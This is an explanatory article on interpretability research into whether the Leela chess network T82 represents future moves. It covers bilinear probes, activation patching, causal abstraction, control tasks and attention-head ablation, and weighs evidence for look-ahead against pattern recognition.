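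The table shows how the criteria apply to the lookup table, which stores whole lines; the recogniser, which checks features of s₀; and the simulator, which makes the moves on an internal copy of the board.

| Criterion | Lookup table | Recogniser | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disturbance | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Replacement | Passes if its later layers can use any mark | Passes if its later layers can use any mark | Passes if its later layers can use any mark |
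| Dependence | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Unfamiliar positions | Fails | Passes only where its learned checks are enough | Passes up to the depth it can simulate |
| Comparison | Fails, because each entry holds one line | Fails unless it weighs several patterns | Fails unless it follows several lines |

Jenner's working definition requires only decoding and disturbance, though a successful replacement would make it much clearer that the researchers had disturbed a future move and not something that merely accompanies it. The commenter p.b., who suspected that T82 relied on pattern recognition, would want evidence of dependence and success on unfamiliar positions before saying that a network looks ahead. Internal search also requires comparison.

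### Causal abstraction

Disturbance, replacement and dependence all involve changing one part of a network and observing what follows. Causal abstraction is a formal framework for such tests. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for research into how networks work internally. Researchers write down an algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for how each variable depends on others. They then map the variables to parts of the network and check whether swapping a part has the effect the algorithm predicts.

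*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. A natural algorithm uses two intermediate variables, B₁ and B₂. B₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 if they differ, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is yes if B₁ equals B₂.

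Suppose one input shows two circles and two stars. B₁ and B₂ are both 1, so the answer is yes. Another input begins with a circle and a square, so its B₁ is 0. If we run the algorithm on the first input but take B₁ from the second, B₂ is still 1 but the answer becomes no. A network that implements the algorithm should also answer no when researchers replace its activations for B₁ with those from the second input. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*, or *activation patching* in research on neural networks. A network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which its answer matches the algorithm's.

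In a small network built by hand, two units can stand for B₁. With the objects coded as numbers x₁ and x₂, one unit computes x₁ − x₂, the other computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The two outputs are equal only when the objects match. In one network that learned the task from examples, researchers found no set of units that stood for B₁, but they found the variable after rotating the coordinates that describe a layer's activations. Tests of this kind therefore often begin with an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates, then convert the result back into activations.

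For the chess simulator, the variables would include the later positions s₁ and s₂ and the rook's move a₃. A test could use a second position much like the g6 puzzle, except that Black can take the knight with a pawn from f7 and so keep the pawn on h7. Researchers would run the network on the puzzle but replace its representation of s₂ with the one from the second position. If the network implements the simulator's algorithm, the mark on h4 should vanish and the knight move should lose probability, even though the puzzle's own board has no pawn on f7.

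A recogniser could produce the same result if it had a check for a second pawn guarding g6, because swapping in the outcome of that check would also lower the knight move's score. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to repeat the swap with many kinds of position. In the simulator, the same part should produce the predicted effect each time, because one working copy holds everything that matters about s₂, whereas the recogniser has different checks for different patterns.

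### Mappings that make the test too easy

The result of such a test depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible function is allowed, any network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm for it, under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the map can identify the input and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. Another is that, at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output, so the map can convert a swapped value into activations that give the predicted answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm itself, and researchers could use one to "find" a simulator in the lookup table.

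Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice with language models. In their task, a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone. The model has to supply the name Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names. With flexible alignment maps, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random parameters, which cannot do the task.

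The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, on the grounds that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear function can extract. In the same study, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which suggests they were tracking something it had learned. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction intuitive but say they cannot justify it formally. It could also miss real mechanisms, since some small networks store sequences in a non-linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case, as of 2025, of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

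Another reply is that the proof shows a suitable map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. But their flexible maps did work on unseen examples in the main experiments, so holding back a random part of the data is not a sufficient safeguard. In chess, researchers could fit the map on some tactical patterns and test it on others, which would combine the criteria of dependence and unfamiliar positions.

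*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too, because such a map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes between inputs and another that controls the output. In a simplified chess example, let x be 1 if the pawn on h7 will be gone by s₂ and −1 if it will still be there, and suppose that no later layer uses x. Let y be the score that decides whether the network plays the knight move, and suppose that the network computes y separately by checking for patterns. Both x and y are 1 in the puzzle and −1 in a similar position where the sacrifice fails.

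Swapping x alone changes nothing, because y is still 1. Suppose, however, that the alignment map uses the coordinates u = x and v = y − x, so both positions have v = 0. If researchers replace the puzzle's u with −1 and convert back, they get x = −1 and y = v + u = −1, and the network rejects the knight move. The network now seems to have used its information about the pawn, but the map has changed the score directly.

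Sutter and colleagues found a real example in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that can add two-digit numbers. Other researchers had proposed that it might use a variable for carrying the one, as in 27 + 64. Two dimensions in the activations, identified with a linear map, seemed to hold this variable, and swapping values along one of them changed the answers by ten, as predicted. But when the team erased both dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them for addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

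The same check would be useful for any supposed copy of s₂ in a chess network. If the network still solved its puzzles after researchers erased the copy, that would be strong evidence that the network had not relied on the copy, though not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a lost component.

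## Decoding future moves from the network's activations

To build a probe for a future move, researchers run T82 on thousands of puzzles and store the activations from one layer. They pair each puzzle's activations with the fact they want the probe to predict, such as the target square of the 3rd move. They then train the probe while keeping T82's parameters fixed, and measure its accuracy on puzzles that were not used in training. High accuracy means that the layer holds enough information for a probe of that type to recover the fact. The probe may still have computed part of the move itself, so researchers usually keep probes simple.

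### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website that generates them automatically from human games. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the advantage for the player to move, and the database gives the principal variation, which in these puzzles is at least three moves long. The team then ran T82 and a much weaker Leela network, Little Demon 2, on the positions along each line and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

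- T82 gives at least 50% to each of the player's moves.
- Little Demon 2 gives no more than 10% to any of the player's moves.
- Little Demon 2 gives at least 50% to the opponent's first reply.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in 40. Most of the others were excluded because the weaker network could solve them. Cruz, who reuses this set, gives the two thresholds for the weaker network as 5% and 70%. Jenner and colleagues chose their thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and say they did not tune the thresholds to the results.

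The first and third conditions give the probe a single line to look for, and the second is meant to leave positions that are hard to judge by simple rules. In the g6 puzzle, the second condition requires Little Demon 2 to underrate both the knight sacrifice and the rook's move to h4, even when the mate is already available. But Little Demon 2 has only 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as T82. T82 might solve these puzzles because it looks ahead or because it can store many more patterns, so the puzzles' difficulty does not favour either explanation.

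The selection also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves have the same target square from 47% to 83%, perhaps because the weaker network handles sacrifices poorly. Jenner and colleagues found that the effects they measured were generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the rest. The set also leaves out quiet positions with several reasonable moves, as well as puzzles in which T82 finds the right move and then drops it. The probe's accuracy on this set therefore does not estimate how often T82 represents a future move in an ordinary game.

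### A probe that compares two squares

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of T82, using that layer's list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

1. It starts from the target square of the 1st move, g6, which the researchers can read from T82's policy output.
2. A learned matrix V reduces the 768 numbers at g6 to 32. Another learned matrix, U, does the same for every square on the board.
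3. For each square, the probe multiplies its 32 numbers by the corresponding 32 from g6 and adds up the products. The total is that square's score as the target of the 3rd move.
4. A function called softmax converts the 64 scores into probabilities. If the probe is right, h4 has the highest.
5. A second probe, with its own matrices, starts from h4 and scores every square in the same way to find the one that the piece leaves, d4.

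Written as a formula, the probability that the 3rd move lands on square y is

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = exp(z(y)) / Σₓ exp(z(x)), where z(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c.

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, h(y) is the list of numbers at square y, c is a learned constant, and the sum runs over all 64 squares x. The probe is *bilinear*, so the score depends linearly on each of the two lists when the other is held fixed. An attention head compares a query with a key in the same way, and the team modelled the probe on one head, L12H12, that often linked t₁ and t₃.

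The team trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% (±1 percentage point) after layer 12, compared with 15% (±2) for the random copy of T82. Changing the probe's settings, including the figure of 32, made almost no difference.

According to the paper's abstract, the probe predicts "the optimal move 2 turns ahead with 92% accuracy". In the results section of the NeurIPS version, however, the 92% is the accuracy for predicting the third move's target square. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the source square or the whole move. A whole-move prediction must get both squares right, so accuracy for the whole move can't exceed 92% and might be lower.

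The average also limits how much of the result can be explained by sacrifices. Even if the probe were right on every puzzle in which the first two moves share a target square, it would have to be right on about 53% of the remaining puzzles to reach 92% overall. That is far above the 1.6% expected from picking one of the 64 squares at random.

The probe's design strengthens the result because each score depends on only two squares. A sufficiently powerful probe with access to all 64 squares could work out the 3rd move for itself. Before the first layer, neither the list at h4 nor the list at g6 records the king on h8 or the rook on d4. The probe can prefer h4 because of those pieces only if T82's attention has already brought information about them to h4 or g6. Attention in the random network also mixes information between squares, but not in a form that lets the probe exceed 15%.

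### Later moves and the opponent's replies

Cruz extended the probing to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. Each puzzle's type has one digit per move, and each new target square gets the next number. The g6 puzzle is type 112 because its first two moves land on one square and its third lands on another.

In seven-move puzzles of type 1123456, decoding accuracy fell for more distant moves. The 5th move was harder to decode than the 3rd, and accuracy on the 7th was only slightly better than with a random network. Accuracy generally rose through the layers and then dropped sharply at the last one. Cruz suggests that the drop occurs because the policy and value outputs rely mainly on the next move and no longer need the later ones.

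The weak result for the 7th move could mean that T82 rarely represents moves so far ahead, but it could also come from the choice of puzzles. Because long puzzles are scarce, Cruz relaxed the filters and still had only about 2,200 puzzles, a tenth as many as in the original set. T82 had to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves, but not to the 5th or 7th. In some puzzles, T82 may therefore represent a different continuation from the one in the database, and the probe would count as wrong even if it decoded that continuation correctly. A small training set would also lower accuracy, but would not by itself explain the fall from the 3rd move to the 7th, because all these moves come from the same puzzles.

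Cruz also probed for the opponent's moves, using five-move puzzles of type 12345. Every move in these puzzles lands on a different square, so the probe could not find the 2nd move by repeating the target of the 1st. Accuracy was high for both players' moves and generally peaked at layer 13. But T82's choice of move changed little when Cruz used activation patching to disturb the target squares of the 2nd and 4th moves. The probe alone therefore does not show that T82 represents Black's replies, because T82 may not use the information. Cruz suggests that the network may use it in a less direct way that patching doesn't easily capture. The information might also be a by-product of features that T82 computes for other purposes, such as which pieces can capture on which squares.

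In the same puzzles, the opponent's 4th move was harder to decode than the player's 5th, which answers it. This could happen even if T82 works out the line one move at a time, because the filters only required the opponent's *first* reply to be clear. At the 4th move, the opponent may have several reasonable options that all allow the same 5th move, which would make the label for the 4th move partly arbitrary.

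### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy alone does not show how much the probe has read from the network and how much it has learned from its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

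A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The complex probe could have done nearly as well by memorising, which would not be apparent from its accuracy on real tags alone.

Hewitt and Liang also tested bilinear probes, which are closer to the chess probe. These had to find the word in a sentence that another word depends on grammatically, much as the chess probe finds one square from another. With default settings, a bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on a random version of it. So a bilinear probe can still memorise, although theirs compared up to 1,000 numbers per word by default, while the chess probe compares 32 per square.

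Jenner and colleagues took the bilinear form from this work but used the random copy of T82 as their control instead of a control task. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Poupart's blog post about the study, accepts either kind of control as a guard against probes that learn correlations in the data instead of reading the model's representation. But only a control task measures what the probe can memorise from T82's own activations, which may make positions easier to tell apart than the random copy's activations do.

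A control task for chess would be of little use if it gave every puzzle its own random label. Positions almost never recur, so no probe could predict the labels of new puzzles, and any probe that worked at all on the real task would have high selectivity. The target square of the 1st move does recur. Among puzzles that begin with a move to g6, some squares are probably much more common than others as the target of the 3rd move, and a probe could learn these frequencies without reading anything specific to the puzzle.

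*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether patching an activation from a chain of reasoning steps will lead to a successful result. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases reported in the main text.

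The equivalent in chess would be to shuffle the 3rd-move targets among puzzles with the same 1st-move target. The g6 puzzle might then be labeled f7, taken from another puzzle whose first move also lands on g6. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn which squares usually follow g6, but not which one follows it on this board. The gap between its accuracy and the original probe's 92% would measure how much of that accuracy depends on the particular position.

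Researchers disagree about how much control tasks show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that random tags make the task unnatural. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method had the lowest selectivity of those compared, although another of its tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

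High selectivity can also be misleading in chess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work, takes it as a sign that the representation itself encodes the property. But a chess move follows from other facts about the board, and a probe might compute the move by combining those facts. Suppose the list at each square recorded whether a white rook would be safe there, and the list at g6 recorded how exposed the black king is. A bilinear probe can multiply the two, so it could give high scores to safe squares when the king is exposed, even if T82 had never combined the two facts. The probe would still fail on random labels, so its selectivity could be high even though it had not found a stored move.

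### Missing baselines

The random network has no chess knowledge, so the gap between 15% and 92% includes everything T82 learned in training, such as which pieces are under attack and which squares are safe, along with any representation of future moves. Networks that have learned some chess but are less likely to look ahead would be more informative baselines.

One option for comparison is a weaker trained network, such as Little Demon 2 or a mid-sized Leela model that rejects the knight sacrifice. If a probe could find h4 almost as well in a network that fails the puzzle, the information would not depend on the ability to solve it. If the probe's accuracy rose only in networks that play the right move, the decoded move would be more closely linked to the network's choice. The comparison would not be perfectly fair, because a smaller network stores fewer numbers per square.

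Another is a small model trained on the same puzzles to predict the 3rd move's target square from the board and the 1st move, without T82's activations. This would show how much of the answer a modest calculation can extract from the board. The filtering is a hint that the model would struggle, since the puzzles kept are ones where Little Demon 2 gives the 3rd move a probability of no more than 10%, even after the first two moves have been played. But Little Demon 2 learned to play whole games, while a model trained on about 15,750 of these puzzles could learn, as the probe could, what their solutions have in common, including that the obvious move is usually wrong.

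McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) made this type of comparison in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, using concepts that people use to describe chess positions. They trained some linear probes on AlphaZero's input and others on its activations, and could predict many concepts more accurately from the activations. Both sets of probes had access to the same board, so the improvement suggests that the network had computed something relevant to those concepts.

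Another problem is that some 3rd moves are already legal in s₀. T82 scores these moves as candidates for the present turn, and a probe might pick up that score rather than a plan to play the move later. This is less likely in the g6 puzzle, where the knight on f4 still blocks the rook's path to h4. Jenner and colleagues do not report separate accuracies for 3rd moves that are legal in s₀ and those that are not. High accuracy on moves that are not yet legal would be better evidence that the probe decodes a future move.

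### Concepts in the present position

Researchers had decoded chess knowledge from networks before anyone looked for future moves. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for many concepts, including passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), mobility and an overall evaluation of the position. They probed every block of the network at many stages of training, then plotted which concepts it had learned, when and in which blocks. Many of the concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly.

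The labels in that study describe the position that the network receives. A conventional chess program can calculate whether a pawn is passed from the current board, without choosing a move for either side. The label h4 in the g6 puzzle depends on two moves that nobody has played, so deriving it from the input takes more computation, and the experimenters also have to establish whose moves it assumes. Both kinds of probing measure correlation and not causation, a limitation that McGrath and colleagues state for their own probing.

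*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) comes closer to plans. It searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that might correspond to concepts new to people. It kept a concept only if it could be taught to another AI agent, and then tested whether four of the world's top grandmasters could learn it from puzzles. The study used each concept to explain a plan, but the explanations it gave the grandmasters included lines from AlphaZero's external search. A concept can help explain why such a plan is good even if the network did not represent the plan's moves in a single forward pass. Jenner and colleagues note that neither of the AlphaZero studies specifically looked for search or look-ahead.

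### Decoding a whole future board

Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz reports decoding a complete future position such as s₂. A probe for the whole board would need a stricter measure than the share of squares it gets right. In the g6 puzzle, only three squares change between s₀ and s₂, so a probe that copied the current board would be right on 61 of 64 squares, or 95%.

A probe would have to get the three changed squares right. It should also give different answers for a similar position in which the same pieces stand on those squares but the best line leaves them there. Otherwise, it might have learned only that knights and pawns near a cornered king tend to move. Passing both tests would show that T82's activations contain the parts of s₂ that make the rook's mate possible, which the probe's accuracy on h4 alone cannot show.

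## Altering the activations on future squares

A probe can find h4 in T82's activations whether or not T82 uses that information to choose the knight move. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the choice. Jenner and colleagues did this with activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one forward pass into another. They ran T82 on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version of its board. They then ran it on the puzzle again, but replaced the 768 numbers at one square and one layer with those from the altered board. The later layers then used the replaced numbers in their computations.

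If the correct move loses probability, the original activations contained information that T82 needed to choose the move and that differs between the two boards. The experiment can't detect information that is the same on both boards, so what it can detect depends on the choice of alteration.

### Finding a change that the weaker network overlooks

For each puzzle, a program generates a few hundred candidate boards, each made by adding one pawn of either colour to an empty square, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. The program discards illegal positions, then applies four rules. The second and fourth use Little Demon 2, the weak network that also helped to select the puzzles.

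1. T82 must give the puzzle's correct move less than 10% on the altered board.
2. Little Demon 2's log odds for that move must not fall by more than 0.2. If it gave the move 10% on the original board, it must still give at least 8.3%.
3. T82's value output (the win probability minus the loss probability) must not rise by more than 0.1. Otherwise the correct move might lose probability only because the change made some other move very good, for instance by putting the opponent's queen where it can be captured.
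4. Of the boards that remain, the program picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

The second rule removes changes that spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square the piece lands on. Jenner and colleagues call the exact cutoffs somewhat arbitrary. They chose the values by hand, looking for boards that seemed interesting, and did not adjust them based on the results.

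In the g6 puzzle, the two boards differ on h6. That square is originally empty, because the rook's check from h4 runs through it, and under these rules the only way to change a single empty square is to add a pawn. The pawn ruins the sacrifice, because Black takes the knight as before but the rook's move to h4 no longer gives check, leaving White a knight down. T82's policy reflects this, but Little Demon 2's hardly does.

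The method should therefore pick out whatever T82 has that Little Demon 2 lacks. As with the choice of puzzles, this difference could be look-ahead or knowledge of more patterns.

### The effect of patching the 3rd move's target

At layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowered the correct move's log odds by 1.88 on average (±0.04). A drop of that size would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

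For comparison, Jenner and colleagues measured the effects of the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves. They took the largest effect in each puzzle and averaged these over all puzzles. The average was 0.55 (±0.01), enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

This comparison is demanding because the puzzle's solution fixes the 3rd move's target square in advance, while the rival square is picked after seeing the results, as the best of 61. Those 61 also include the 1st move's starting square, which the policy output reads directly.

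Patching the altered square before the first layer amounts to giving T82 the altered board. Under the selection rules, this takes the correct move from at least 50% to less than 10% in every puzzle, a fall of at least 2.2 in log odds. Patching one square that looks the same on both boards produces much of that effect, with a fall of 1.88.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

The square where patching has the largest effect changes across layers. In the g6 puzzle, it is h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The averages over all puzzles show the same pattern, moving from the altered square to the 3rd move's target and then to the 1st move's target. The 3rd move's target is important up to about layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's target dominates after layer 12. By then, patching h4 has little effect because attention has already moved the information T82 uses from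 h4 to other squares.

The set-up forces this course to begin at h6, the only square where the boards differ, and to end at f4 and g6, the two squares the policy output uses to score the knight move. Any network that played the right move on both boards would show the same beginning and end.

T82 passes much of the information about the extra pawn from h6 to g6 through h4, a square that is empty on both boards and that no piece reaches until the 3rd move. It could have passed all of it directly, since attention can link any two squares. This indirect route is the strongest single reason to think that T82's computation is organised around the later move.

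The squares of the opponent's move show no comparable effect, which matches Cruz's patching results for the 2nd and 4th moves. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't make the 1st move look worse. The method may also be responsible. In the g6 puzzle, Black takes the knight whether or not there is a pawn on h6. If the reply is the same on both boards, T82 may represent it the same way in both passes, and patching would change nothing.

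### Sacrifices, the value output and unsolved puzzles

The averages come mostly from puzzles like this one, in which the first two moves land on the same square. In the other 17%, the pattern is similar but the effects are much weaker. Jenner and colleagues suggest that T82 may have components specialised for sacrifices. If so, the 1.88 figure describes how T82 handles one family of tactics more than how it handles lines in general.

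In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Jenner and colleagues measured only the policy. They argued that their findings should carry over to the value output, since both outputs share 15 layers. In the conference version, they tested this by measuring the log odds of the win probability, and the results were similar overall.

The value result removes one doubt about the policy results, that the correct move might lose probability only because patching has raised another move's score. A fall in the win probability means that T82 rates the whole position lower. But because the two outputs draw on the same layers, the value result is a check on the measurement rather than independent evidence.

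Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching experiment, building on the original code, with 8,648 puzzles in which T82 has the correct move at some intermediate layer but doesn't play it. Patching the 3rd move's target square again had unusually large effects in the middle and late layers, fading after layer 11. The effects were somewhat smaller than in the original experiment, which they attributed to the correct move's lower starting probability. Jenner and colleagues had kept only puzzles that T82 solves, so the repetition shows that the effect does not depend on that restriction.

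### The 5th and 7th moves

To test whether the effect extends to later moves, Cruz sorted the puzzles into the types introduced with the probing results. In type 112, for example, the first two moves share a target square and the third lands elsewhere. Splitting type 112 further by the pieces' starting squares made no significant difference, so Cruz ignored starting squares. Cruz reported results for types with more than 50 puzzles.

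In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the 5th move's target square noticeably lowered the correct move's log odds. The size of the effect varied widely, and Cruz found that it depended on how the last three moves were related. In the table, A, B and C stand for different squares.

| Last three targets | What happens | Three-move type | Five-move type | Effect of patching C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
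| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The same order appears for the 3rd and 5th moves. For the 7th move, the effects are small. AAC and ABC are about equal, and ACC is still the weakest. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of T82's look-ahead and that T82 may process the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves in similar ways.

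The order is less regular for moves in the middle of a line. For example, in five-move puzzles of types 11223, 12223 and 12334, patching the 3rd move's target had about the same effect in all three types, although their first three moves follow different patterns (AAC, ACC and ABC). Cruz also proposed the order after seeing the results, so the same puzzles are not an independent test of it.

T82 seems to have a mechanism that it can apply at several depths, but only to certain arrangements of captures. The mechanism treats moves 3 to 5 much as it treats moves 1 to 3, so it is more general than a separate pattern for each kind of five-move combination. But T82 depends heavily on a move that follows a sacrifice and hardly at all on a recapture, and a network that played each line through on an internal board would have no obvious reason to do that.

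### Puzzles with two good lines

All the results so far concern a single line. Cruz also looked for puzzles in which T82 divides its probability between two. Call the lines A and B, so that 1A and 3A are the player's moves in one line and 1B and 3B the player's moves in the other. Cruz required that:

- T82 gives at least 30% to each of the two first moves, and at least 70% to each later move of both lines once the earlier ones are on the board.
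- One of the lines is the principal variation, which has three moves and does not end in checkmate.
- The four moves 1A, 3A, 1B and 3B all land on different squares.
- The altered board spoils both lines.

Of more than four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

Patching the target of 1B consistently raised the odds of 1A, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, since the two moves compete for the same probability. More tellingly, patching the target of 3B often raised the odds of 1A, and the reverse also held. Cruz takes this as evidence that T82 considers more than one line.

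Some of the rise is automatic. Suppose T82 gives 45% each to 1A and 1B and 10% to everything else, and patching 3B cuts 1B to 20% without affecting the scores of the other moves. The policy output converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 100%, so 1A rises to about 65%. This would happen even if T82 scored each line separately, without comparing the two.

The result does show that the effect is specific. If patching a future square merely harmed T82's play in general, it should tend to harm both good first moves. Instead, patching 3B tends to harm the first move that prepares 3B but not the other. This links the information on each future square to its own line, which the single-line experiments could not do. However, a recogniser with a separate set of checks for each line would behave the same way.

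The evidence is also limited. Cruz shows results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. The effects differ between the groups and are smaller than in the experiments with one line, perhaps partly because T82 clearly favours one of the first moves in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

In Jenner's unpublished trial, T82's forecast fell only when the team disturbed both winning first moves. The trial avoids the problem of competing probabilities because it measured the value output. But the evidence is anecdotal, since Jenner told Filan that it was something they "tried once" on a few puzzles they had set up, and that they did not know how to find many more automatically. Cruz had the same problem with Lichess's four million puzzles, and found none of type 112 in which T82's top two moves both lead to mate on the 3rd move.

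### Other reasons why a square might matter

The extra pawn on h6 also means that a rook on h4 would attack up the column only as far as h6, instead of h7 as in the puzzle. T82 might record this at h4 as routine information about open lines on the present board, without representing any plan to put a rook there.

Jenner considered an objection of this kind in the interview with Filan. He thinks it unlikely that the third move's target squares "happen to be heuristically important", because patching them has a larger average effect than patching the most important other square in each position.

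This is convincing evidence against the idea that T82 stores only routine information. The pawn on h6 shortens the column for a rook on h3 or h5 just as it does for one on h4, so h4 would not stand out if T82 needed only general facts about open lines. But the result doesn't count against the pattern-recognition account, in which T82 checks h4 because the rook will land there. Patching would then replace "the mate works" with "the mate is blocked" and lower the knight move's score, even if T82 had never played through the capture on g6.

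A second difficulty is that the effect is inconsistent across puzzles. Jenner told Filan that effects are often large where they occur, cutting a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10% or lower, but that some puzzles show basically none. The team looked at several of these by hand and could explain each one away, but he conceded that these explanations should perhaps not convince readers. He called the inconsistency one of the big reasons to be sceptical.

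Jenner guesses that look-ahead always runs but that simpler rules have often already determined the move. That fits these cases only in part. The altered board is always chosen so that the change affects T82's move, so even in a puzzle where patching the 3rd move's target does nothing, T82 stops playing the correct move when it receives the whole altered board. The information must therefore reach the output by another route. T82's layers may send it directly to the 1st move's squares, or spread it over so many squares that patching one at a time has little effect. Cruz lists such distributed effects among the things that patching can miss. A simpler rule may be determining the move in these puzzles, but it would have to respond to the change on the board and be absent from Little Demon 2.

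### Putting a different future move in place

All these experiments remove information about a future move without supplying a different one. The winning line fails on the altered board, so patching h4 in effect gives the later layers the information that there is no mate. This meets the disturbance criterion, but replacement requires that T82 switch to a first move that suits a different future move.

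In Cruz's plots, patching squares outside the main line at the last layer often sharply lowers the correct move's odds. The square responsible was usually the target of the first move that T82 would choose on the altered board. Patching that square brings in an already computed score for a rival move. This replaces the present move rather than a later move that the present one prepares.

Lin and colleagues made a more exact substitution in BT4, the newer Leela network. In their example, White's queen can give mate by taking a pawn on h7, but BT4 gives that move a probability of only 28.75%. A black knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from defending h7. Lin and colleagues had isolated a *feature*, a component of the activations with one identifiable meaning, that marks the squares an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7 but not on h7.

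Copying the feature's activation from g7 to h7 made BT4 behave as if the rook defended the pawn, which it did not. The probability BT4 gave the mating move fell to 9.32%, and a later feature that marks squares where the queen can give mate became 31.5% weaker on h7. But the false information concerned the current board and the move was a mate in one, so the experiment does not test whether BT4 represents lines of several moves.

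Jenner told Filan that the team had no such result for future moves in T82 from adding directions found with the probe. In networks that play Sokoban, a much simpler puzzle game, researchers have replaced one plan with another.

Cruz's two-line puzzles would be a good place to try the same in chess. Researchers could look for one altered board on which only line A works and another on which only line B works. They would then copy the activations for the target squares of 3A and 3B, leaving the squares of both first moves alone. If T82 followed the future moves, it should switch between 1A and 1B depending on which board the activations came from. Success would show that information on the future squares can change the present choice in either direction, but not how T82 derived it.

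Cruz acknowledges that the study cannot definitively determine whether T82 is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Cruz proposes testing the network on positions unlike those in its training data, or on versions of chess with slightly different rules, where learned patterns should help less.

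## Tracing how information about future moves travels

In the patching experiments, the most important square changes at around layer 12 from the 3rd move's target (h4 in the g6 puzzle) to the 1st move's target (g6). Only attention moves information between squares in T82, so one or more attention heads must make this transfer. Each attention weight in a head links one pair of squares, so researchers can cut a single connection, leave the rest of the network alone, and test whether the choice of move depends on it.

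### A head that links the 3rd move to the 1st

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of T82's 360 heads in turn, using the same altered boards as before. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. Each of this head's 4,096 weights controls how much one square takes in from another. The team noticed that the weight from the 1st move's target square to the 3rd move's target square (g6 to h4 in the g6 puzzle) was often large. It was the largest of the head's weights in 29.8% of puzzles, whereas a weight picked at random would be the largest in about 0.02%.

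The team tested whether T82 depends on this information, since a large weight alone does not show that it does. They set this one weight to zero, an *ablation*, and let the rest of the forward pass run as usual. In more than 10% of puzzles, the correct move's log odds fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

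The team describes L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", meaning from the square of a later move in the line to the square of an earlier one. The transfer happens within a single layer of the network.

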